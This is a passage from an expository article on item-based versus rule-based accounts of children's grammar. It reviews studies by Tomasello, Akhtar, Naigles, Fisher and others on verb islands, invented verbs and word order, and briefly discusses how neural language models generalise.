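# Item-based and rule-based accounts of child language, and how neural language models generalise

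## What do the two accounts of child grammar claim?

Children learn to speak the language around them within a few years, and almost none need lessons. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how children acquire its grammar, the patterns by which words change form and combine into sentences. In the generative tradition, which the linguist Noam Chomsky began, a speaker's knowledge of grammar consists of abstract rules or principles, and part of it is innate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello is the best-known defender of the rival view, usage-based theory, which holds that children learn grammar from the utterances they hear, using abilities such as imitation and pattern-finding that they also use outside language. Both names cover families of theories. Ambridge (2024), in *Language Acquisition*, compares them to the names of musical genres, which critics find useful but artists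 often reject. Recently, both sides have also begun to argue about a new kind of learner, the neural language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Tomasello's daughter produced sentences like "See Daddy's car" among her first longer utterances. She had already been saying "See ball" and "See Mommy," and also "Daddy's shirt" and "Daddy's pen." On the usage-based account, she had two small patterns, "See ___" and "Daddy's ___," and put a phrase made with the second into the slot of the first. She had to understand that "Daddy's car," like "ball," can pick out something to look at, but she did not need to know what a verb is.

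A generative linguist would draw the same sentence as a tree. "See" is a verb, a verb can combine with a noun phrase to make a verb phrase, and this noun phrase contains another one, "Daddy," as possessor. These rules apply to categories of words rather than to "see" or "Daddy" in particular, so a child who has this grammar and knows the words "push," "Mommy" and "chair" could also say "Push Mommy's chair." A child with only the two word-based patterns would first have to learn "Push ___" and "Mommy's ___." Because both accounts can explain the original sentence, researchers have to look at everything a child says over some period, and at what she never says.

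Usage-based linguists call a learned pairing of form and function a construction. It can be as small as a word or as general as subject-verb-object. "See ___" is an item-based construction because it is tied to one word and has an open slot. An exemplar is an instance that a speaker has met and remembered. A speaker who works by analogy treats a new case as she has treated similar exemplars. A rule is an operation over a category or variable, and it applies equally to every member, however rare or odd. In Ambridge's example, a child who says "a dinosaur" may have a rule that determiners go before nouns, or she may be reasoning from "a cat" and "a dog." Either way she shows productivity, meaning that she extends a pattern to a word she has not heard in it. The two sides disagree about abstraction, which is knowledge that holds for a class of words and not only for individual ones.

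### The generative account

Generative linguists start from what adults know about their language and ask what a child must already have to learn it. Many assume continuity, meaning that at every age the child's grammar has the same kinds of categories and rules as the adult's. Toddlers don't talk like adults, and these linguists usually explain this by distinguishing competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker says on a given occasion). A two-year-old may know how to build a full sentence but leave out half of it because her memory is limited. This explanation is reasonable, but unless researchers measure the memory limit separately, they can use it to account for almost anything missing from children's speech.

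Dupre's *Innateness and Language* describes a looser version of continuity, in which a child's grammar may differ from that of the adults around her but is always one that some human language could have. Adult speakers of Mandarin take their equivalent of "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" to mean that Ted skipped at least one of the two. Children learning Mandarin at first take it to mean that he ordered neither, as English speakers do with the English sentence, and they can hardly have copied that reading from their parents. However, in a related experiment on Korean, children seemed to settle on one reading or the other at random.

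Universal grammar is generative linguists' name for innate, language-specific constraints, and over the decades they have proposed putting less and less into it. In the 1980s it consisted of a set of fixed principles together with parameters, which work like switches. A child learning English hears a few sentences in which the verb comes before its object and sets the switch one way; a child learning Japanese sets it the other way. The input triggers a choice between options that the child does not have to learn. In the later minimalist program, Chomsky and others try to get by with a single operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one, plus a store of words and links to meaning and sound. Part of the motive is evolutionary, as Dupre explains. The species had to acquire whatever children do not have to learn, and language is young by biological standards. In *Poverty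 of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, write that they too want to cut the language-specific endowment, "ideally to a logical minimum."

Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, stress that children still have to learn. A child must find out from the speech around her that English has a passive and what its verb form looks like. In their view, innate constraints keep certain hypotheses from ever occurring to her. Lidz and Gagliardi (2015) describe a space of possible grammars, from which experience helps the child select.

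### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Berwick and colleagues support the case for such constraints with an example from outside language. Experimenters let young bees forage only in the late afternoon, on a few sunny days. When the bees first went out on a heavily overcast morning, they still found the food, and their dances back at the hive gave directions that were correct for the morning sun, which they had never seen. The bees' knowledge of the sun depended partly on experience but went beyond what they had seen.

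Chomsky's best-known linguistic case concerns yes-no questions. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and never into "Is the man who tall is in the room?" The argument then goes like this:

1. Adults know that the auxiliary verb at the front of the question is the one from the main clause, wherever it stood in the string of words.
2. Simple pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" fit that rule, but they fit "move the first auxiliary" just as well.
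3. Sentences that would tell the two rules apart are so rare that a child may never hear one, and yet children do not make the mistakes that the wrong rule would produce.
4. So the preference for the right rule comes from the child and not from the evidence.

Dupre points out that step 4 shows only that the child contributes something. To get from there to universal grammar, a nativist needs a further argument that the contribution is specific to language. It might instead be a general human preference for grouping things into units within units.

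Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accept the logic but dispute the facts in step 3. They examined four of the best-supported cases in the literature and concluded that none held up, since linguists had mostly asserted, without counting, that the crucial sentences were missing. They were careful not to conclude that nativism is false. Tomasello replies in *The usage-based theory of language acquisition* that children hardly need the crucial sentences. A child who understands that "the man who is tall" refers to one person will treat it as one unit and won't be tempted to take a word out of it. He grants that this amounts to knowing that grammar depends on structure, but denies that the structure has to be purely formal.

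Berwick and colleagues answer that the puzzle concerns meaning as well as word order. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is also a sensible question, and speakers know this without being taught. A learner that puts the words in the right order but allows both meanings has not learned English. This seems right, and it means that any proposed alternative must also explain how learners rule out the second meaning.

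A related argument is that children cannot learn which sentences are ungrammatical just from never hearing them. They never hear "What will Selim sell his car and?", but they never hear most grammatical sentences either. Pullum and Scholz treat this as a separate problem and suggest that children may learn constructions piecemeal and so never make a broad generalisation that would need restricting. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how broadly children generalise.

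### The usage-based account

Tomasello bases his account on communication. He argues that by about their first birthday, children have two sets of skills that evolved for purposes other than language. One is intention-reading, which lets them work out what someone is trying to get them to attend to or do. The other is pattern-finding, which covers categorisation, analogy and keeping track of what occurs where. In his account, children first try to understand whole utterances, and they learn individual words as a by-product. If a child hears "ball" in "There's the ball," "Gimme my ball" and "Where's your ball?", and it has the same function each time, she can separate the word from those utterances and use it herself.

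From there grammar develops in stages. At around 18 months a child may put two words together, as in "Ball table" for a ball on a table. At about the same age, children use patterns with one fixed word, such as "More ___." Word order carries no meaning in these patterns, so "Gone juice" and "Juice gone" mean the same thing. Children then learn item-based constructions, in which order or endings mark who does what to whom, but separately for each verb. At this stage a child knows where the kisser and the kissed go with "kiss" but has not yet formed the categories subject and object.

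In the last stage of Tomasello's account, which begins between two and three years of age, children build abstract constructions such as the transitive, in which one participant acts on another. Summarising the theory as "children memorise phrases" leaves out this stage. Adults have many abstract constructions, so an English speaker who hears "The dax got mibbed by the gazzer" knows roughly what kind of event took place without knowing any of the content words. These constructions are general patterns, but they differ from generative rules in that each has its own meaning and speakers arrive at them by comparing utterances.

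Type frequency is how many different words show a pattern, and token frequency is how many times each word occurs. On the usage-based view, hearing many different verbs in the same frame helps a child see what they have in common and so supports a general pattern, while hearing one verb repeatedly in one frame entrenches that particular use.

Dupre notes that Tomasello's theory, too, relies on a range of innate abilities for attention, cooperation and understanding other minds as well as for finding patterns. But Tomasello denies that any of them exists specifically for grammar.

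### Four questions in one dispute

People who argue about "rules versus usage" are often arguing about several questions at once. One is whether grammar is innate or learned, where "innate" means language-specific. Another is whether a speaker's knowledge is abstract or belongs to particular items, and a third is which kind of knowledge develops first. A fourth is whether a speaker who generalises has stored a general pattern or computes it afresh from exemplars each time she speaks.

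Usage-based researchers disagree about that last question. Ambridge's encyclopedia entry concedes that they are not always clear whether a construction like subject-verb-object exists in the speaker's head or is the linguist's shorthand for a fuzzy cluster of remembered utterances. In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) took the radical position that speakers store only exemplars and handle new cases by analogy on the spot, giving more weight to the exemplars most similar to the new case. One of his reasons was that no stored category seems to have the right boundaries. A pattern that allows both "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" must still exclude "John laughed Bill."

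Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) replied that brains and machines can store exemplars, but that forming categories and storing abstractions is a fundamental part of what both do. Judging whether two phrases are similar can also require abstraction. Someone who has heard "the cat's tail" can go on to produce "my neighbour's cat's tail," but the similarity between them is abstract, in that both have a noun phrase inside a noun phrase. Within a year, Ambridge had changed his mind. *Abstractions made of exemplars* (Ambridge, 2020) called the choice between exemplars and abstractions something of a false dichotomy and adopted the mixed view described in its title.

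Answering one of the four questions does not settle the others. An innate trait can appear late, as adult teeth do, so a child who starts with item-based phrases might still have an innate grammar that matures at age three. Conversely, a fast learner might form an abstract category from a few months of listening, so early abstraction does not prove innateness. Pearl's *Theory and predictions for the development of morphology and syntax* combines universal grammar with statistical learning from the input.

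A learner can acquire rules without an innate grammar. One of the alternatives that Berwick and colleagues criticise is a program that uses general-purpose statistical inference to choose between types of grammar, given a body of sentences. Its designers supply the candidate types, but they need not build in a preference for structured rules, and the program ends up with a system of rules. Berwick and colleagues think it fails on their examples, but that is an objection to how well it works, not to whether such a learner is possible.

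### What a language model adds

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that control those steps are called weights, and they start out random. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give the network a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. (Some models fill in hidden tokens in the middle instead.) An automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual token more probable, and repeats this billions of times with other stretches of text. Companies train chatbots further on examples and ratings of good answers, but the models get most of their grammar from prediction.

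A trained neural language model processes every sentence using only its weights, the same ones each time, and each weight has been shaped by a great many sentences. Nobody gives the model a list of nouns or a rule for forming questions, and it does not look anything up in its training text. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that were frequent in training, so the weights can hold something like stored examples, and they may also hold something like rules.

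Ambridge reports that the old division between usage-based and generative researchers largely carries over to neural language models. Usage-based researchers see the models as learners that do without innate grammar. Generative linguists answer that we can learn about as much about human language from them as we can about bird flight from airplanes. Usage-based theorists also have a reason for caution, because Tomasello has argued that networks which learn only from the distribution of words cannot explain acquisition. In his view, children learn language by understanding what other people are doing with it. A model trained only on text has no people to understand, so at best it can test the pattern-finding half of his theory.

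Any such test needs material that the model has not seen, which can differ from the training data a little or a lot. The training distribution is the kinds of text that the training data come from and how frequent each kind is. A new sentence usually falls well within it, since most sentences longer than a few words are new. To go beyond it, researchers can use a nonce word, which is a word invented for the experiment, such as "dax." They can also combine a familiar verb with a familiar construction if the two never occurred together in training. Or they can remove every instance of a sentence pattern from the text, train a model on the rest, and test whether it can handle the pattern. The last two methods require knowing what was in the text, which is why much of this work uses small models that the researchers train themselves.

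Researchers use nonce (made-up) words and withheld combinations to test whether a child's or a model's knowledge is abstract. To find out what is learned first, they record the same child over many months or save copies of a model at intervals during training. Testing whether grammatical knowledge must be innate requires training a network with no built-in grammatical categories on about as much speech as a child hears. If the network learns the rule for forming questions, that would count against the claim that general learning cannot do so, though children may still acquire the rule some other way.

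The hardest question to settle from behaviour is whether children store a general pattern as a rule or compute it afresh by analogy, because a good analogy and a rule often give the same answer. The best test is to compare how well the pattern extends to different words. A rule should work equally well for common words, rare words and words that resemble nothing familiar, whereas analogy should work less well when there is little to compare with. With a neural language model, researchers can also inspect the network, change its internal states and see how the output changes.

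## What shows that early speech is built around particular words?

Tomasello and others first studied diaries and recordings of children's speech, and then taught children invented verbs, to find out whether early grammar is built around particular words.

### Diaries and recordings

In a 1992 book, Tomasello analysed a diary of his daughter's speech during her second year. Most of what she said was correct by adult standards, but she used verbs very unevenly. While she used "cut" only in the frame "Cut ___," she used "draw" in several frames, including "Draw ___ on ___" and "Draw ___ for ___." She marked the past tense on some verbs and not on others. A new use of a verb was nearly always an old use of the same verb with one small change. The best predictor of how she would use a verb on a given day was how she had used it over the previous few days, which was a much better guide than how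 she used other verbs that day. Tomasello (2006), in *Construction Grammar For Kids*, adds that when she learned to express location with one verb, he found no sign that she could automatically do the same with other suitable verbs.

He proposed the verb island hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, each early verb has its own small grammar, with little connection to those of other verbs. Instead of subject and object, the child has "drawer" and "thing drawn" for "draw", and "hitter" and "thing hit" for "hit".

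One child's diary is weak evidence for a general theory, but Elena Lieven and colleagues (1997) found much the same in 12 English-speaking children between the ages of two and three. At first these children used almost every verb in only one sentence frame, and 92% of their earliest multi-word utterances came from each child's first 25 word-based patterns. The patterns differed from child to child. In a later breakdown, about 60% of the utterances came from patterns with a slot, such as "There's a ___" and "I want a ___", and about 31% were frozen phrases that the child repeated whole. The same children used "a" and "the" with largely different sets of nouns.

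Languages with many verb endings are another test, because a child with a general rule for endings could apply it to every verb. An Italian verb has six forms in the present tense, one for each combination of person and number. Pizzuto and Caselli followed three Italian children from about 18 months to three years of age and found that they used 47% of their verbs in one form, 40% in two or three, and 13% in four or more. About half of the verbs in the last group were very common irregular verbs, which children have to learn by rote anyway. Rubino and Pine (1998) studied a child of about three who was learning Brazilian Portuguese. The child's verbs usually agreed with their subjects in the first person singular, which adults use often, but did so much less reliably in the third person plural, which adults use less.

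These counts can underestimate what a child knows, because a recording catches only a small part of what she says. A verb that she says once on tape can appear in only one form. Even a child who had mastered every Italian ending would leave many forms unrecorded, especially if she talked mostly about what she herself wanted.

In a study published in 2003, Lieven, Behrens, Speares and Tomasello recorded a two-year-old for five hours a week over six weeks, capturing perhaps 8 to 10% of everything the child said. They searched the earlier recordings for the closest match to each utterance in the final hour. Of the 295 multi-word utterances in that hour, the child had already said 63% in exactly the same form. About three quarters of the new ones differed from an earlier utterance by a single change. For instance, the child said "Where's the butter?" after saying "Where's the ___?" with other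 words hundreds of times. Only about 5% of everything the child said that hour required more than one change. In *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances*, Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello applied a similar method to four children and matched between 78% and 92% of their multi-word utterances to strings and patterns the child had used before.

So a two-year-old could produce most of her sentences by making small changes to old ones. That does not prove that she does, because a child with a full abstract grammar would also say "Where's the ___?" hundreds of times if she often wanted to know where things were.

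### Teaching children invented verbs

Researchers can control what a child has heard by teaching her invented verbs. Tomasello and Patricia Brooks (1998) did this with two-year-olds, using verbs for unfamiliar actions. A child might watch a bear make a sock roll or spin in a special way while the experimenter said, "The sock is tamming." This sentence is intransitive and mentions the sock but not the bear. Then a dog did the same thing to a new toy, and the experimenter asked, "What is the doggie doing?" The natural answer is a transitive sentence such as "He's tamming the car." But the child had never heard "tam" with an object, so she could give this answer only if she knew something about transitive sentences that was not tied to this verb.

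Very few children gave it, only 6% at age 2;0 and 19% at 2;6 (2;6 means two years and six months). Each child also learned a second invented verb, which the experimenter did use in transitive sentences, and nearly all of them produced transitive sentences with that one. They were therefore able and willing to say a sentence of the required length with a verb they had just learned.

When researchers taught invented nouns to children of 22 months, the children used them freely in sentences where they had not heard them, so young children are not cautious with every new word. Toddlers seem to have something like a category of noun well before they treat verbs as a class. Children under three did no better with new verbs when they had to act out a transitive sentence instead of saying one, so speaking was not their only difficulty.

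Other experiments varied the sentence in which children first heard the verb. Tomasello compiled the results, some of which appear below.

| How the experimenter used the verb | Share of children who then used it in a transitive sentence |
|---|---|
| "The sock is tamming" | 6% at 2;0, 19% at 2;6 |
| "Tam, Anna!" | 6% at 2;0, 13% at 2;6, 38% at 3;0 |
| "This is called gorping" | 7% at 1;10, 13% at 2;1, 10% at 2;9, 25% at 2;10, 20% at 3;1, 80% at 3;8 |
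| "Ernie's getting meeked by the dog" | 20% and 35% at 2;10 (two groups), 55% at 3;5 |

In the studies of English-speaking children older than four, the figures ranged from about two thirds to 100%, although some are proportions of responses rather than of children. The few studies of Hebrew and Spanish showed a similar rise. Errors such as "Don't giggle me," which also extend a pattern to a new verb, are rare before about age three.

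A child who scores low may still have the category of verb. Fisher (2002), in *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition*, questioned Tomasello's assumption that anyone with this category would use a new verb in sentence types they had not heard it in. Adults have a reason to hold back too. We can say both "The ball rolled" and "She rolled the ball," but we can say only "The ball fell," not "She fell the ball." Someone who has heard only "The sock is tamming" does not know whether "tam" works like "roll" or like "fall."

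This is a good objection to the first experiment. It applies less to the experiments that used "This is called gorping," because that sentence does not suggest that the verb cannot take an object, and most two-year-olds still did not use it with one.

### Will children copy an impossible word order?

Akhtar (1999), in *Acquiring basic word order*, used a test that largely avoids Fisher's objection. English verbs differ in whether they take an object, but not in whether the object comes before or after them. Akhtar taught children three invented verbs, one in normal English order ("Elmo dacking the car"), one with the verb at the end ("Elmo the car gopping") and one with the verb at the beginning ("Tamming Elmo the car"). The verbs described actions such as knocking a toy down a curved chute. The 36 children were in three equal groups, with average ages of 2;8, 3;6 and 4;4.

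If children fix English word order early by setting a single parameter, they should know that it applies to every transitive verb, and even the youngest should correct or avoid sentences that break it. If they learn order separately for each verb, they should accept whatever order they hear with a new verb.

To exclude repetitions of what the adult had said, Akhtar counted only sentences in which the child named a different character or toy from those in the experimenter's sentences. Abbot-Smith, Lieven and Tomasello (2001) report in *What preschool children do and do not do with ungrammatical word orders* that the four-year-olds changed the odd orders to English order 96% of the time. The three-year-olds did so 59% of the time and the two-year-olds about half the time. The rest of the time, the younger children said things like "Tigger the fork dacking."

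The children who copied odd word orders weren't just trying to please the experimenter. Akhtar played the same game with 11 of them using a verb they already knew, as in "Elmo the car pushing," and they mostly corrected the order. They also copied the odd orders no more often in the second session than in the first.

The individual results don't fit either prediction neatly. Of the 12 two-year-olds, one always copied the odd orders, one always corrected them, and five did both. Two avoided the odd verbs but used the normal one, and the other three produced no full sentences with any of the new verbs. A two-year-old who says both "Tigger the fork dacking" and "Tigger dacking the fork" knows something about English word order in general, though not enough to apply it every time.

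Abbot-Smith and her co-authors then tested children with an average age of 2;4, using shorter sentences. A toy duck swung out of a puppet theatre and around a pole, and the experimenter said "Meeked the duck." The children corrected this order 21% of the time, against 72% for "Jumped the horse," whose verb they already knew. Children of 3;9 corrected the new verb's order 66% of the time. The 21% figure fits the trend but is based on very little speech, since the sixteen younger children together produced only about 19 usable sentences with the verb they had heard in the odd order, and corrected four. They were more than four times as likely to reproduce the order when they had heard a new verb in normal order ("The cow baffed") than in the odd order. Apparently "Meeked the duck" sounded wrong to many of them, even though they seldom corrected it.

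### Do children know more than they can say?

Generative linguists can explain these results, too, by limits on performance. Tomasello (2000), in *Do young children have adult syntactic competence?*, replied that the continuity assumption behind this explanation has never had strong empirical support. He also argued, more specifically, that the control conditions were about as demanding as the tests. If a child can say "He's tamming the car" after hearing "tam" used that way, then limited memory for three-part sentences cannot explain why she fails to say it after hearing only "The sock is tamming."

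The odd word orders are even harder to explain by a limit on performance. Such a limit might make a child leave words out, but "Elmo the car gopping" is as long as "Elmo gopping the car," so a child who knew that English verbs come before their objects would gain nothing by putting the object first. Abbot-Smith and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who thinks these children have general competence has to explain why about half of them were willing to produce ungrammatical sentences of their own.

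The psychologist Virginia Valian had proposed a more precise, testable version of the performance account in 1991. On her view, young children know which verbs need an object ("want"), which cannot have one ("fall"), and which can be used with or without one ("eat"). Because objects make sentences longer, children should at first prefer verbs that don't need one and leave out optional objects. They should use more objects as their capacity grows.

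Theakston, Lieven and colleagues, in *The role of performance limitations in the acquisition of verb-argument structure*, tested this with recordings of nine children. When they sorted the verbs into Valian's three classes, they found the trends she had predicted. But when they looked at individual verbs, the frames a child used with a verb followed those her mother used with it, whether or not the frames had an object. They also pointed out that limited capacity might restrict what children learn in the first place, since longer frames are harder to learn. This weakens Valian's case for early abstract knowledge but does not refute such knowledge, because a child with an abstract category of verb would still have to learn from her parents how people use each verb.

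Tomasello also doesn't think a late-maturing innate grammar would explain the results, because children between two and three already use the transitive with familiar verbs. If this shows that the relevant genes are active, it is hard to see why the same children can't use the transitive with a new verb. The linguist Nina Hyams defends innate grammar differently. She argues that a parameter changes abruptly in the child's internal grammar while the child's speech changes only gradually, because other factors also affect speech. As Akhtar says, researchers can observe only what children say and do, so it is hard to know how to test this.

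### What caregivers say

Since children's verbs follow their mothers' verbs so closely, it matters what mothers say. Parents use a rather small part of English with toddlers. In *A construction based analysis of child directed speech*, Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Tomasello (2003) analysed the speech of 12 English-speaking mothers (about 17,000 utterances, according to Cameron-Faulkner and Hickey (2011) in *Form and function in Irish child directed speech*). They sorted the utterances into types such as questions and imperatives, then looked at how each utterance began. If a mother used the same opening of one to three words at least four times, they counted it as a frame.

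Only about 15% of the mothers' utterances had subject-verb-object form. Most were questions, commands, fragments, or sentences built on a form of "be," such as "That's a ___." Fifty-two openings, including "Are you ___," "Let's ___" and "What did ___," accounted for 51% of everything the mothers said, and 45% of their utterances began with one of 17 words. Eight openings covered 77% of the sentences with "be," and 20 covered 67% of the questions. The children used many of the same openings, and for some of these, the children whose mothers used them more often also tended to use them more often.

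Mothers often repeat the same openings when talking to children, even in Russian, where word order is freer than in English. A Russian speaker can put the words of "I saw my brother" in any of 24 orders. *Lexically Restricted Utterances in Russian, German, and English Child-Directed Speech* (Stoll, Abbot-Smith and Lieven, 2009) compared four Russian-speaking mothers with six German-speaking and six English-speaking ones. Repeated openings accounted for 70% of the Russian mothers' utterances, 80% of the German mothers' and 86% of the English mothers'. Each mother used about 80 to 140 of these openings on average, depending on the language. The openings shared by at least half of the mothers accounted for 56% of utterances in Russian and over 60% in the other two languages.

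The definition of a frame is broad enough to include a single word, so "He ___" is a frame if a mother begins four sentences with "he." Most of the Russian frames were only one word long, and common words begin many sentences in any kind of speech. Still, the counts show that a child who looks for repeated openings will find plenty of them. There is also some evidence that children store longer strings. Stoll and her colleagues cite an experiment by Bannard and Matthews (2008) in which children repeated common four-word strings faster and more accurately than rarer strings whose individual words were just as common.

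Frames would also help a learner who started with no grammar. A computer model that the psychologist Morten Christiansen helped to develop starts without grammatical categories and picks out word-based frames as it processes child-directed speech. Using the frames it found in English, the model could account for over 70% of what children between two and five said. Its success does not show that children learn in the same way, but it does show that simple prediction and recognition, with a limited memory, can account for much, though not all, of what young children say.

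### From particular words to general patterns

Usage-based theorists still need to explain how a child who starts with "Where's the ___?" ends up with adult grammar. Tomasello's explanation begins with imitation, which for him includes understanding what the other person is trying to do. A young child who watches an adult try and fail to open something will reproduce the intended action of opening it, and she copies deliberate actions more readily than accidental ones. Similarly, she learns "Where's the ball?" as a way to find out where the ball is. Everyone agrees that people learn idioms by imitation, because no innate grammar could tell you that "That won't go down well with him" means that he won't like it. Tomasello claims that children at first learn ordinary sentences by imitation too.

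The child then notices what stays the same. Anyone who says "Where's the ___?" is looking for something, but the thing varies, so the slot comes to stand for whatever the speaker is looking for. Children can stretch a slot quite far. One child said "Allgone sticky" while watching her mother wipe candy off her hands. No adult would say that, and it used to be a standard example of early abstract grammar. Tomasello thinks it shows only that the child knew what sorts of things can be "allgone."

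Patterns of this kind still share a word, but "She kissed me" and "I hit Jeffrey" have nothing in common that would show a child they have the same structure. To explain how children might connect such sentences, Tomasello borrows the psychologist Dedre Gentner's idea of structure mapping, which is that people compare two situations by matching the things that play the same role in each, even if those things look nothing alike. Ibbotson and Tomasello (2009), in *Prototype constructions in early language acquisition*, give the example of "The car is towing the boat" and "The truck is towing the car." A learner who went by appearance would match the two cars, but one who understands the events matches the car in the first sentence with the truck in the second, because both are towing something. By comparing many verbs like this, a child can move from kissers and hitters to a general role for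 whoever acts on something. When Tomasello first applied this idea to grammar, he conceded that there were no good data on how children do this.

He also suggested that children need a critical mass of examples before they can generalise, and that type frequency (here, the number of different verbs) may matter most. Childers and Tomasello tested something close to this by training children aged 2;6 on sentences like "He's ___ing it" with a range of verbs. Afterwards, about 85% of the children used a new verb transitively without having heard it used that way, roughly four and a half times the rate in studies without training.

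This is the strongest evidence for the proposed route, since children generalise soon after getting the kind of input they need according to the theory. But a nativist could argue that if a short training session is enough, perhaps children already had the pattern and the training only made it easier to use.

Pronouns may be particularly helpful to children learning word order. The children in Akhtar's study almost never used a pronoun when they copied an odd order, but about half of their corrections contained pronouns. In the study by Abbot-Smith and colleagues, children used a pronoun in only 3 of the 76 sentences with the odd order. A child may therefore know that "he" comes first and "it" comes last before knowing where subjects and objects go in general.

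Ibbotson and Tomasello use a related idea to explain why generalising takes so long. In "He's pushing it," a listener can tell who is pushing from the word order, from the form of the pronoun "he," and from the fact that people push things more often than things push people. In typical sentences all these clues point to the same answer, so a child can understand what she hears for a long time without working out that word order alone would be enough.

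Finally, children combine patterns they already know. Diessel and Tomasello looked at the earliest complex sentences of six children, such as "I think it's in here," which in adult grammar is one sentence inside another. The children hardly ever said "he thinks" or "I thought," and almost never said "I don't think" or "I think that." For them, "I think" seems to have been a fixed phrase meaning something like "maybe," which they put in front of a sentence they could already say.

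Children's questions show traces of the same process for years. Ambridge and colleagues found that four-year-olds failed to put the auxiliary before the subject more often in questions that should begin with "What do" than in those that should begin with "What does." If the children were applying one rule for moving auxiliaries, the choice between "do" and "does" should have mattered less. Caroline Rowland's work suggests that children get a question right when they have often heard its opening words together, and improvise when they have not.

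### How strict are the verb islands?

The strong version of the verb island hypothesis predicts that a two-year-old who has heard a verb only in an odd word order will never correct that order. Akhtar's two-year-olds did so about half the time, and she concluded that her results do not support the strong version. One possibility she considered is that two-year-olds have more general knowledge of verbs than researchers had thought. Another is that their knowledge is tied to other words, such as "he", or "grapes", a word children mostly hear after verbs. Both could be true. In either case, children don't organise their early grammar around verbs alone.

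Lieven had helped to collect much of the evidence for item-based speech, but she too came to prefer a weaker claim than the strong hypothesis that children don't generalise across verbs until late in their third year. In *Developing constructions* (Lieven, 2009), she says it is much more likely that partial generalisations build up from the beginning. At first they might cover only sentences that start with "I" or "you," or only verbs for actions with an obvious effect. She also grants that the processes by which children are thought to combine constructions remain "very unclear."

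The weaker claim fits the data better but is harder to test. If a child's knowledge of the transitive can be partial, how much of it she shows will depend on which verb the experimenter invents, whether the sentences contain "he" or "Ernie," and whether she has to produce a sentence or only recognise what it means.

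## What shows that young children already have abstract grammar?

A child who never says "He's tamming the car" may still understand it. Psychologists test this with preferential looking, a method Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues pioneered in 1987. The child sits on a parent's lap in front of two screens showing different events, and a voice from between the screens says a sentence that matches only one of the events. The parent keeps their eyes closed to avoid influencing the child. Researchers film the child's eyes and calculate the share of looking time spent on the matching screen. If the sentence doesn't help children identify the matching event, they should average about 50%.

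Researchers have found signs of general grammar in children under two by measuring where they look on a screen, which is easier for children than speaking or acting out a sentence with toys. Others have looked for general grammar in recordings of children's speech by examining how they combine "a" and "the" with nouns. Researchers still disagree about how much grammar a child needs to produce either result.

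### Two kinds of event

Letitia Naigles (1990) showed 25-month-olds two videos of a duck and a bunny. In one, the duck did something to the bunny, and in the other, each animal moved on its own. Children who heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" looked longer at the first video, and children who heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping" did not. The children had never heard the verb "gorp" before, so they must have used the sentence's form to work out what kind of event it described.

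This takes only a little abstraction. A child only has to know that when a new word stands between two nouns, one participant is acting on the other. She doesn't have to know which one is acting, since she would have looked at the same screen if she had heard "The bunny is gorping the duck." Tomasello also suspected that children took the word "and" as a sign that the animals were doing something side by side.

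In *Quantifying the syntactic bootstrapping effect in verb learning*, Cao and Lewis combined the results of 60 experimental conditions of this kind, with 849 English-speaking children. On average, the children did better than chance, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect appeared with transitive sentences but not with intransitive ones. There were also signs that some unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished, and under the most pessimistic assumption about these, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

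The effect did not grow with age, even though the children ranged from about 15 to 42 months. This counts somewhat against usage-based theory, because if children build up the pattern gradually, older children should show a stronger effect. However, a trend is hard to detect in an effect this small.

### Fisher's critique and the reply

Fisher used findings like these in her 2002 critique of Tomasello. She pointed out that not every verb can take an object, and argued that young children may know more than they can put into a sentence. They may also misunderstand the new verb. A child who hears "The sock is tamming" might think tamming is something a sock does by itself, and so have no reason to use the word for what a dog does to a car.

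Tomasello and Abbot-Smith (2002), in *A tale of two theories*, replied that the events themselves were not misleading, because other children had learned the same verbs for the same events from transitive sentences and then used them in new transitive sentences. They accepted that an intransitive sentence might have misled some children, but this could not explain the experiments with passives. "Ernie's getting meeked by the dog" mentions both participants, as did all of Akhtar's sentences with odd word orders, yet younger children still had trouble. The difficulty of speaking did not seem to explain the results either, because children under three had found acting the sentences out no easier. They admitted that none of their controls was perfect, but thought the controls together excluded the most obvious alternatives.

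Fisher also pointed out that Akhtar's two-year-olds used a new verb more readily if they had heard it in normal English order. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith took this point seriously, since Abbot-Smith had found the same thing in children aged 2;4. They suggested that young two-year-olds have a weak general pattern for transitive sentences, which gets stronger as they hear more examples. A weak pattern might be enough for a child to look at the correct one of two screens, but not enough for her to act out a sentence or say one.

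This is plausible and would explain why different tasks give different results. But without a separate measure of how strong a child's pattern is, it has the same weakness as the generative account's appeal to performance limits.

The reply also noted that no looking experiment had yet shown that young two-year-olds know which noun names the one who acts. Fisher had tried to show this in 2000 with sentences like "The duck is gorping the bunny up and down," but a child could choose the right video just by understanding "bunny up and down."

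### Using word order to find out who is acting

*Learning Words and Rules* (Gertner, Fisher and Eisengart, 2006) reports four experiments with children of 21 and 25 months. The children saw two screens showing the same two characters, with a different one acting on the other in each. On one screen, for instance, a duck wheeled a bunny back and forth on a wagon, while on the other the bunny tipped the duck in a rocking chair. The children heard "The duck is gorping the bunny! Find gorping!" Either action could have been gorping, so they could choose correctly only by knowing that the duck, which comes first in the sentence, is the one that acts.

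Children of both ages looked longer at the matching screen. In the experiment with the clearest result, 21-month-olds spent 70% of their looking time on it, and in another, 25-month-olds spent 56%. The preference appeared within the first two seconds of the first test. Children also showed it when the sentence contained only one full noun phrase, as in "Who is kradding the boy?"

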